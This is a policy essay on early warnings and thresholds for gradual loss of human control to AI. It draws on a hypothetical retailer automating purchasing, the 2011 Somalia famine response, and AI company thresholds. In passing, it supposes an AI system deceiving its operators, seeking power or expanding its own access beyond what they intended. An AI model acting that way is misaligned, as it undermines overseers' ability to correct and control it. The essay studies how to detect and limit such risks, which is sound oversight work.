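The argument for warning only of intent is that it keeps warnings rare and useful. Modern societies depend on electricity, banks and container ships without treating it as an attack. A regulator would know what to restrict if it learned that a particular system was deceiving its operators, but might not know where to begin if it learned that an industry relied heavily on AI. Intent also affects how urgent the problem is, as it did for the retailer's managers.

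The weakness of this position is that some slow routes involve no hostile intent. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that requires no power-seeking, so analysts who waited for evidence of intent would never raise an alarm about it. Even if a system did seek power, the evidence might be no stronger than in the table of invented percentages.

Stix and colleagues have developed the alternative furthest for AI. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which a sufficiently advanced AI system has, or could acquire, enough capabilities, resources, access and permissions to cause a loss of control once a catalyst occurs. The catalyst could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They compare the state to sitting on a powder keg, which is dangerous whether or not anyone intends to light it.

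Society could reach this state in two ways. People might put capable systems into critical roles under competitive pressure, or a system might expand its own access beyond what its operators intended. A warning about vulnerability would be the same in both cases, so the analyst would not have to determine which was happening before issuing it. The analyst would also be examining fairly concrete things, namely where an organisation uses a system, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do.

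Stix and colleagues think that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control, since no complex technology works perfectly forever. How long this takes depends on how likely a catalyst is each year. If the chance were a constant 10 per cent a year, a catalyst would probably occur within seven years. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would still be only about 40 per cent after fifty years, and people might use that time to reduce the risk. Stix and colleagues call a loss of control "suspended" when the conditions for it exist but it has not happened, and they believe that good safeguards might keep it suspended indefinitely. Apollo Research's summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends delaying entry into the state of vulnerability for as long as possible and then maintaining the suspension.

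The concept needs some adaptation for slow routes. Stix and colleagues studied loss-of-control events that do great damage, and explicitly excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain. Their account includes a catalyst, while the route that Kulveit and colleagues describe may never have one. The underlying idea still applies, because even when nothing is about to force people to take decisions back, they can ask whether they still could.

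Barrett and colleagues draw on safety engineering to support the same approach. They write that a control system can become inadequate before any failure occurs, and that it is often only a matter of time before some event exposes the weakness. Regular audits can detect the decline, as can reviews whenever an organisation changes its systems. It is also a warning sign if an organisation does neither.

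The main objection to warning of vulnerability is that the alarm would never stop. The retailer's stock lasts three weeks. In month 6 its staff could have taken back purchasing in two weeks, but by month 18 they would have needed four months. An alarm that sounded whenever recovery took longer than the stock lasted would have started between those months and continued for years while the shelves stayed full. Managers would soon ignore it. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions of loss of control will lead people to raise false alarms, and their own concept of a state of vulnerability could have the same effect. They also admit that nobody knows when society will enter that state, so a warning about society might begin too early and then continue indefinitely.

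The best reply is to report the size of the vulnerability and whether it is growing. The retailer's recovery time exceeded its stock by about 14 weeks in month 18, 36 weeks in month 36 and 75 weeks in month 48. Managers would learn more from three reports with those figures than from an alarm that had been on since the first year. Building inspectors do roughly the same when they find a blocked fire exit. They give the owner a deadline for clearing it instead of setting off the fire alarm.

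Measuring vulnerability also avoids some of the earlier problems. The retailer's timed exercise does not depend on the system's reports about itself, so analysts who had come to trust the system too much would find it harder to explain away a bad result. Publishing the standard would also be fairly safe. If a regulator required every large retailer to be able to restore human purchasing before its stock ran out, a company that only just complied would still have enough time to restore it.

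The approach works less well for persuasion, because nobody can run a timed exercise in which officials recover the opinions they would have had without an AI adviser. As rough substitutes, analysts could record how many ministries rely on the same adviser and how often officials consult anyone else.

Evidence of intent is hard to get and often ambiguous, so it makes sense to look first where the vulnerability is greatest. A 1 per cent suspicion about a system that the retailer could replace in two weeks might justify a closer look when its contract is next renewed, while the same suspicion about a system that would take eighteen months to replace would justify an investigation now.

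## Thresholds and action when there is no event

Regular reports on recovery time would show the retailer how exposed it was, but the managers would still have to decide when to act. In a war, the enemy largely determines the timing, because a government that sees an army mobilising has to respond before the army attacks. On a slow route, each month looks much like the last. Handing over another twelve product lines is a small step, and delaying an objection by a month does little harm. Managers could reason this way for four years without making an obvious mistake in any one month.

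Any threshold on such a route is partly arbitrary, since nothing special happens when the system gets its 101st product line. MCDC similarly concluded that governments cannot respond to every incident in a hybrid attack, so they have to decide what level of hostility they can reasonably tolerate. An arbitrary line, such as a voting age of 18, can still work if people agree on it before they reach it.

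### Four places to draw a line

The simplest substitute for an event is a limit on total change. The retailer's board might require its own approval before the system buys more than 100 of the 200 product lines. On the earlier figures, the system would reach this limit in about month 12, when people could still have taken purchasing back within two or three months. The limit stops small steps from adding up unnoticed. But it treats all product lines as equal, so the system could stay below 100 lines while handling most of the spending. The limit also does little once the board has approved the 101st line. And a company that stopped at 99 lines could still lose the buyers who used to handle them.

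The board could instead limit the speed of delegation, for example to five new lines a month. The company was handing over ten in month 6, so this limit would have affected it early. Slower delegation gives people time to notice mistakes in the first lines before they hand over many more. But at five a month, the system would have all 200 lines after 40 months without anyone breaking the rule. The speed would then drop to zero while the recovery time kept rising.

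A limit on lost reversibility is closer to what matters. The company might require that people always be able to take back purchasing before its three weeks of stock ran out. It would have reached this limit soon after month 6, well before the other measures looked alarming. Recovery time is hard to measure, though, because managers who find the limit inconvenient can choose easy product lines for the annual exercise. Recovery time can also jump if two experienced buyers resign in the same month. Halting further delegation wouldn't fix that, because the company would have to hire and train replacements, so it would need a margin, perhaps acting when recovery would take two weeks instead of three.

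The last option is a review on fixed dates, whatever the readings. The board would decide every January whether the system should keep its purchasing role. This requires no threshold, and directors might notice something that nobody had thought to measure. But if the reviews fell in months 6 and 18, the system would gain 125 lines between them. Reviews also tend to become routine, especially if the directors rely on a summary that the system wrote. A stricter version would end the system's authority automatically unless the board renewed it. That works only while the company can still manage without the system. By month 48 the board would have to renew, because nobody else would be left to do the buying.

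These limits fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. The retailer could use recovery time as its main limit, the number of lines as a quick check between exercises, and the January review in case both are wrong.

### When acting pays

None of this settles how much evidence of danger should be enough. A standard way to decide is to compare the expected benefit of acting with its cost. Let *p* be the probability that the slow route is really under way, *L* the loss if it runs its course, *s* the share of that loss which action now could still prevent, and *c* the cost of acting. Acting pays when

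*p* × *L* × *s* > *c*

In a hypothetical example, the threat would cause a loss of 100, and acting against it would cause a loss of 1. As evidence accumulates over five years, the estimated probability of the threat doubles each year, while the share of the loss that action could prevent falls. The last column shows the probability above which acting that year would prevent more expected loss than it causes.

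| Year | Probability | Preventable share | Benefit of acting | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 16% | 0.15 | 2.4 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 32% | 0.02 | 0.64 | 50% |

Acting is worthwhile in each of the first four years. Someone who waits to be 30 per cent certain will not act until year 5, when they will spend 1 to gain 0.64. Many managers would want even more certainty before disrupting a profitable business. The probability needed to justify acting also rises steeply over time, so the threshold should start very low, while action can still prevent most of the loss, and rise from there instead of staying fixed.

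The benefit is greatest in year 3, but that doesn't justify waiting until then, because in year 1 nobody knows that the probability will climb, and most 2 per cent suspicions come to nothing. Suppose each year a suspicion is equally likely to double or to disappear. Acting at once gains 1.8 and loses 1, for a net gain of 0.8. Waiting until year 2, and acting only if the suspicion has doubled, produces a net gain of 1.8 half the time, or 0.9 on average. Waiting until year 3 produces a net gain of 2.2 a quarter of the time, or 0.55 on average. Spending a year collecting evidence is therefore slightly better than acting immediately, but waiting a second year is worse than either.

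The example assumes that somebody knows all four quantities and can measure loss and cost on the same scale. It also assumes a single action whose cost never changes. The retailer's cost of acting would rise over time, because keeping a buyer is cheaper than training one from scratch, and that strengthens the case for acting early. Different numbers can reverse the result. If acting cost 4, it would never be worthwhile, and if the loss were 1,000, it would be worthwhile even in year 5.

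For an AI takeover, the rule's weakest point is the size of the loss. People who think a takeover would be the worst event in history can choose a number so large that the rule justifies almost any action on almost no evidence. The rule is safer for comparing dates, because doubling the loss doubles the benefit in every year, and year 3 still ranks above year 5 whatever number is used.

The rule also measures the value of reversibility. If the retailer paid to keep enough buyers in practice, and the preventable share stayed at 0.7, acting in year 5 would gain 22.4 instead of 0.64, so the managers would have time to wait for better evidence.

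### Famine warning and Somalia

The best-documented attempt to act on slow warnings concerns famine. Analysts rate food insecurity using the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which has five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. An area is in famine when at least one in five households faces an extreme lack of food, more than 30 per cent of people are acutely malnourished, and two people in every 10,000 die each day.

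The IPC therefore has two kinds of threshold. Analysts can project some months ahead how many people will be in each phase, which leaves time to act, but they can confirm phase 5 only after many people have died.

In Somalia in 2011, donors waited for phase 5. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the American government funds, forecast poor rains as early as August 2010 (Center for Global Development, *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy*, 2011). A specific famine warning followed in March 2011 (FEWS NET, *When early warning is not enough*, 2012). By July, FEWS NET and a UN-run unit had issued 78 bulletins and given more than 50 briefings (Bailey, *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, Chatham House, 2012).

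The UN declared famine in two regions of Somalia on 20 July 2011 and in four more areas over the next two months. Donors gave $309 million in the seven months before the first declaration and $316 million in the month after it. Australia's response was typical: its officials noticed the deterioration early in the year and secured a $3 million grant in March, but an evaluation by its foreign affairs department found that the country responded at scale only after the declaration.

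The famine killed about 258,000 people. *Facing famine*, a study of how Somalis survived it, reports evidence that deaths had peaked by the time of the declaration.

### Why 78 bulletins were not enough

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) divides a successful warning into three parts: analysts have to understand the threat in time, the message has to reach the right people, and those people have to be willing to act. In Somalia the first two mostly worked but the third failed, as it had when American forces advanced towards the Chinese border in Korea.

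Bailey interviewed 30 people from donors, aid agencies and warning services to find out why. Officials in donor governments feared spending money on a crisis that did not happen, because an auditor could trace the decision to them and it might end their careers. If they waited and people died, many governments would share the blame. They could also expect little credit for preventing a famine, because it is hard to prove that one would have happened without their money.

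Donors also responded much more to deaths and malnutrition, which are late signs, than to failed rains or food prices, which are early ones. In February 2011, FEWS NET warned that poor rains from April to June could bring a severe crisis, but one donor told Bailey that this was "not useful to unlock resources". In a review of later droughts in the region, Groupe URD (2019) pointed out that aid takes time to arrive, so donors who wait for malnutrition to rise will always be late.

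In aid agencies, staff in the region were supposed to raise the alarm and headquarters to decide what to do, but it was often unclear who at headquarters was responsible for deciding. Some staff forwarded a warning by email and considered their duty done. One interviewee said that agencies kept no written record, so nobody could later establish whether anyone had made a decision.

Much of this could happen at the retailer. A manager who halted delegation for no visible reason would have to explain the lost savings at the next budget meeting, while one who let it continue would share responsibility with everyone else. The number of buyers on staff would fall early on, but the evidence would not be persuasive until shelves were empty.

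The lack of an automatic trigger only partly explains the late response in Somalia. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, blame the war above all. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled the worst-affected areas and had banned the World Food Programme. American anti-terrorism law exposed aid workers to prosecution if supplies reached the group. Funding for the region had halved since 2008, mainly because the United States withdrew support. Agencies didn't ask for more money before famine was declared because they thought the request was politically unrealistic. An automatic trigger might have released funds in March, but it would not have given agencies access to the areas al-Shabaab controlled or changed American law.

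### The drought that came next

Drought returned in 2016 and affected more of the country. More than twice as many people as in 2011 lost their livelihoods or access to basic services (Clayton, Ibrahim and Yusuf 2019, *The 2017 pre-famine response in Somalia*). This time, donors had committed or pledged half the requested money by March 2017 and provided $900 million by August. Agencies were reaching three million people a month. There was no repeat of the 2011 famine, and many of those involved credited the quick response.

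The evidence doesn't support attributing the improvement to better triggers. After 2011, aid agencies in Somalia agreed on a framework for early action and a set of indicators to trigger it. *From early warning to early action in Somalia* found broad agreement that the resulting dashboard was valuable. Yet Clayton and colleagues report that agencies did not fully share or update the indicators, or use them to hold anyone to account in 2017.

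Many of the people in charge also remembered 2011 and were determined not to repeat it. The government was stronger than in 2011, and more local organisations could deliver aid. Some agencies already had contracts and flexible funds, which, according to VOA, let them switch to emergency preparation once it became clear in June 2016 that the drought would last. Even so, Clayton and colleagues concluded that the response was late, because adapted programmes should have begun on a large scale in 2016.

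Memory of a recent disaster is a poor basis for AI policy because there has been no AI takeover to remember. Even when a disaster has happened, as with a famine, the officials who remember it eventually retire.

### What pre-agreed money changed

A better test of triggers began in 2019, when the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, and its partners designed a scheme that settled the forecast, the plan and the money in advance. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Somalia* (2021) gives the exact rule. The projected share of people in phase 3 or worse had to exceed 20 per cent. Either that share also had to be projected to rise by a further 5 per cent, or more than 2.5 per cent of people had to be projected to be in phase 4 or worse.

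The rule combines a threshold for total hunger with evidence that hunger is getting worse. A threshold for the total alone might trigger the scheme every year in a country where hunger is always widespread, while looking only at the increase could miss a bad situation that had stopped getting worse.

Forecasts met the conditions in February 2021, with 21.5 per cent of Somalis likely to reach phase 3 or worse and 3.2 per cent likely to reach phase 4. The UN's emergency fund, CERF, allocated $20 million, which paid for food, vaccines, cash and 28 boreholes, and reached 661,166 people. It was the first money of the year for the drought, and it came early enough to drill the boreholes before conditions worsened. CERF reports that the money also encouraged other donors.

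In 2011, an official who wanted to act early had to prove that a disaster was coming. Under the scheme, action was the default once the forecast met conditions that had already been debated in a calmer period.

In an earlier activation, in June 2020, the forecast reached 22 per cent because of locusts, floods and COVID-19, but the plan was for drought. According to *UN OCHA Anticipatory Action*, the lack of a drought-specific trigger left people unsure what to do. The UN released $15 million anyway. This was probably reasonable, since hungry people need help whatever the cause, but a plan for drought may contain the wrong actions for locusts.

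The recipients were less impressed than the organisers. Axiom's *Beneficiary Assessment for Independent Evaluation of Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia* (2021) surveyed people from four of the 2020 projects. Most said the help had improved their lives, but in three of the four projects fewer than half described it as early. Axiom found that some of the work had gone very slowly. Even when money arrives on time, help can come late if the organisation that receives the money takes months to act.

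The sums were also small. Twenty million dollars is about 2 per cent of what donors provided by August 2017. In 2026 Médecins Sans Frontières said that only about $300 million was available for Somalia, compared with $2.2 billion in 2022 (Dhacdo, *Somalia ‘coming close to another famine’ amid conflict and climate shocks*, 2026). A trigger can't release money that nobody has set aside. The retailer would have the same problem if a rule required it to restore human purchasing at a certain point but it had no budget for hiring buyers.

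### Rules based on a lasting speed-up

Some AI companies have adopted thresholds that don't depend on an incident. One of Anthropic's tests is whether AI has produced a lasting twofold speed-up in AI progress. This suits slow change because a company could cross the threshold without any model misbehaving. But the threshold is a limit on speed, so progress at 1.9 times the old rate would never cross it, however long it continued.

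The evidence so far shows how hard the test is to apply. In September 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of its research at 26 per cent, but that figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did that 26 per cent instantly, and people did the rest one step after another at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude may also help people with the other 74 per cent, or lower, because the whole effort may have to wait for computing power.

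METR's November estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, came closer to the quantity in the test. The threshold of 2 is well inside that range, so honest analysts with the same evidence could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it. The figure is somewhat lower if the test counts only the acceleration that AI caused.

A company can write down in advance how it will treat such uncertainty. It could act when the upper end of the range passes 2, when the central estimate does, or only when the lower end does, which is much like waiting for phase 5. On METR's figures, only the first rule would already require action.

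The word "lasting" also creates a delay. Waiting makes sense, because a brief jump may come from one good model release. But if analysts require the doubling to continue for a year, the company will make what used to be two years of progress before they can confirm it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a more demanding test of the same kind. A model reached the highest risk level for self-improvement if it caused a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept doing so for several months. Three months at that speed would equal fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI called this a lagging indicator and paired it with a leading one, the arrival of a superhuman AI research agent.

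A threshold also needs an action attached to it, and the companies' position on this looks weaker than the UN's. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards seven months before it published the September figure. A company that decides what to do only after crossing a threshold will have the same arguments about cost and competition as if it had set no threshold.

### Readings that belong to nobody

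Company thresholds can also miss the loss of an industry's ability to recover. Suppose 50 retailers use AI purchasing systems, and each could restore human purchasing in three weeks by hiring 20 experienced buyers. Each would pass a test of reversibility. But suppose they all use the same faulty system, so they all need buyers in the same month, and only 200 such buyers are looking for work. Then 40 of the retailers will be unable to restore human purchasing in time, even though none had crossed its threshold.

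Similarly, if five AI developers were each advancing at 1.9 times the old rate, none would reach a threshold of twice that rate, even though the whole field would be moving almost twice as fast as before.

No manager could fix this alone, because a retailer that trained extra buyers would pay the full cost and then lose some of them to competitors. Donors faced the same difficulty in Somalia, where no single government could prevent the famine and none felt responsible for it.

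Under the international Basel III rules, banking regulators can require every bank to hold more capital when lending across a country grows too fast, even if each bank looks sound. A regulator for AI use could similarly require all large retailers to keep more trained buyers, or hold more stock, once a national measure of recovery time passed a published level. The regulator would need data from every firm, which few governments currently have the power to demand, and authority over firms that had done nothing wrong.

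The regulator might not be neutral. *Five levels of famine prevention* observes that national governments often lead IPC analyses, which can be a problem because they have a stake in the result. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies, as Kulveit and colleagues imagine, would have a similar reason to prefer a reassuring reading. As a precaution, a separate body could publish the reading, so that the government would at least have to explain in public why it had not acted.

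### False alarms and late action

The obvious objection to low thresholds is that most alarms will be false. In the invented case, an organisation that acted at a probability of 2 per cent would be wrong 49 times out of 50. Sensitive statistical rules add more false alarms. People who receive too many warnings stop reading them. MCDC adds that a very low threshold for responding to hybrid attacks can create a tense atmosphere that makes miscalculation and escalation more likely. If a regulator treated every automated order as a threat, companies might stop reporting them.

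Somalia provides some evidence of fatigue. Malnutrition in many areas is always above emergency levels, and one aid worker told Bailey that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year". Bailey thought this had arguably made the aid system less responsive to warnings in 2011.

Responding late can cost much more. Bailey used a study of droughts in Kenya and Ethiopia, done for the British government, that compared early help, such as buying livestock before the animals weakened, with a late emergency response.

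| | Early action | One emergency response | Chance of crisis at which early action breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wajir, Kenya | $85 million | $257 million | 33% |
| Southern Ethiopia | $209 million | $1,614 million | 13% |

The last column applies the decision rule to these figures and assumes that early action would make the emergency response unnecessary. In southern Ethiopia, donors could act early on a one-in-seven chance and still expect to save money. The calculation leaves out the people who die while donors wait, and including them would lower both percentages considerably.

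Nobody has comparable figures for AI, and they would probably vary widely with the action. Keeping a list of former buyers costs almost nothing, while banning AI purchasing across an industry would be very expensive and might do serious damage if the systems were harmless.

It is also hard to learn from past alarms, because a warning that helps prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm. In April 2026 the Somali district of Burhakaba was at risk of famine. *Somalia hunger, malnutrition crises persist* (Axadle, 2026) reports that malnutrition there had eased by September, after good rains and an expanded aid effort. Nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from the aid. If the retailer kept its buyers and never needed them, its managers would also struggle to judge whether the money had been well spent.

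Bailey proposed phasing the response to deal with false alarms. The first warning would release a small amount of money for planning and for "no regret" measures, which are useful even if the crisis never comes. Larger sums would follow at agreed points as the evidence improved. A phased plan for the retailer might look like this.

| Time needed to restore human purchasing | Action agreed in advance | Cost if the alarm is false |
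|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Keep a list of former buyers and run an exercise | Very small |
| 3 weeks | Hand over no more lines and replace any buyer who leaves | Some lost savings |
| 6 weeks | Take back enough lines to keep a full buying team in practice | Higher wages for as long as it lasts |

With such a plan, most false alarms would cause little disruption, so the managers could tolerate many of them. The most disruptive step comes last, when the evidence is better. The managers still can't wait for near-certainty before taking it, because the share of the loss that people can prevent may be falling faster than the evidence is improving.

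The plan should also name who decides at each stage and require that person to give a written reason, even for a decision to do nothing. The 2011 warnings passed through many offices where no one had to explain their decisions in writing.
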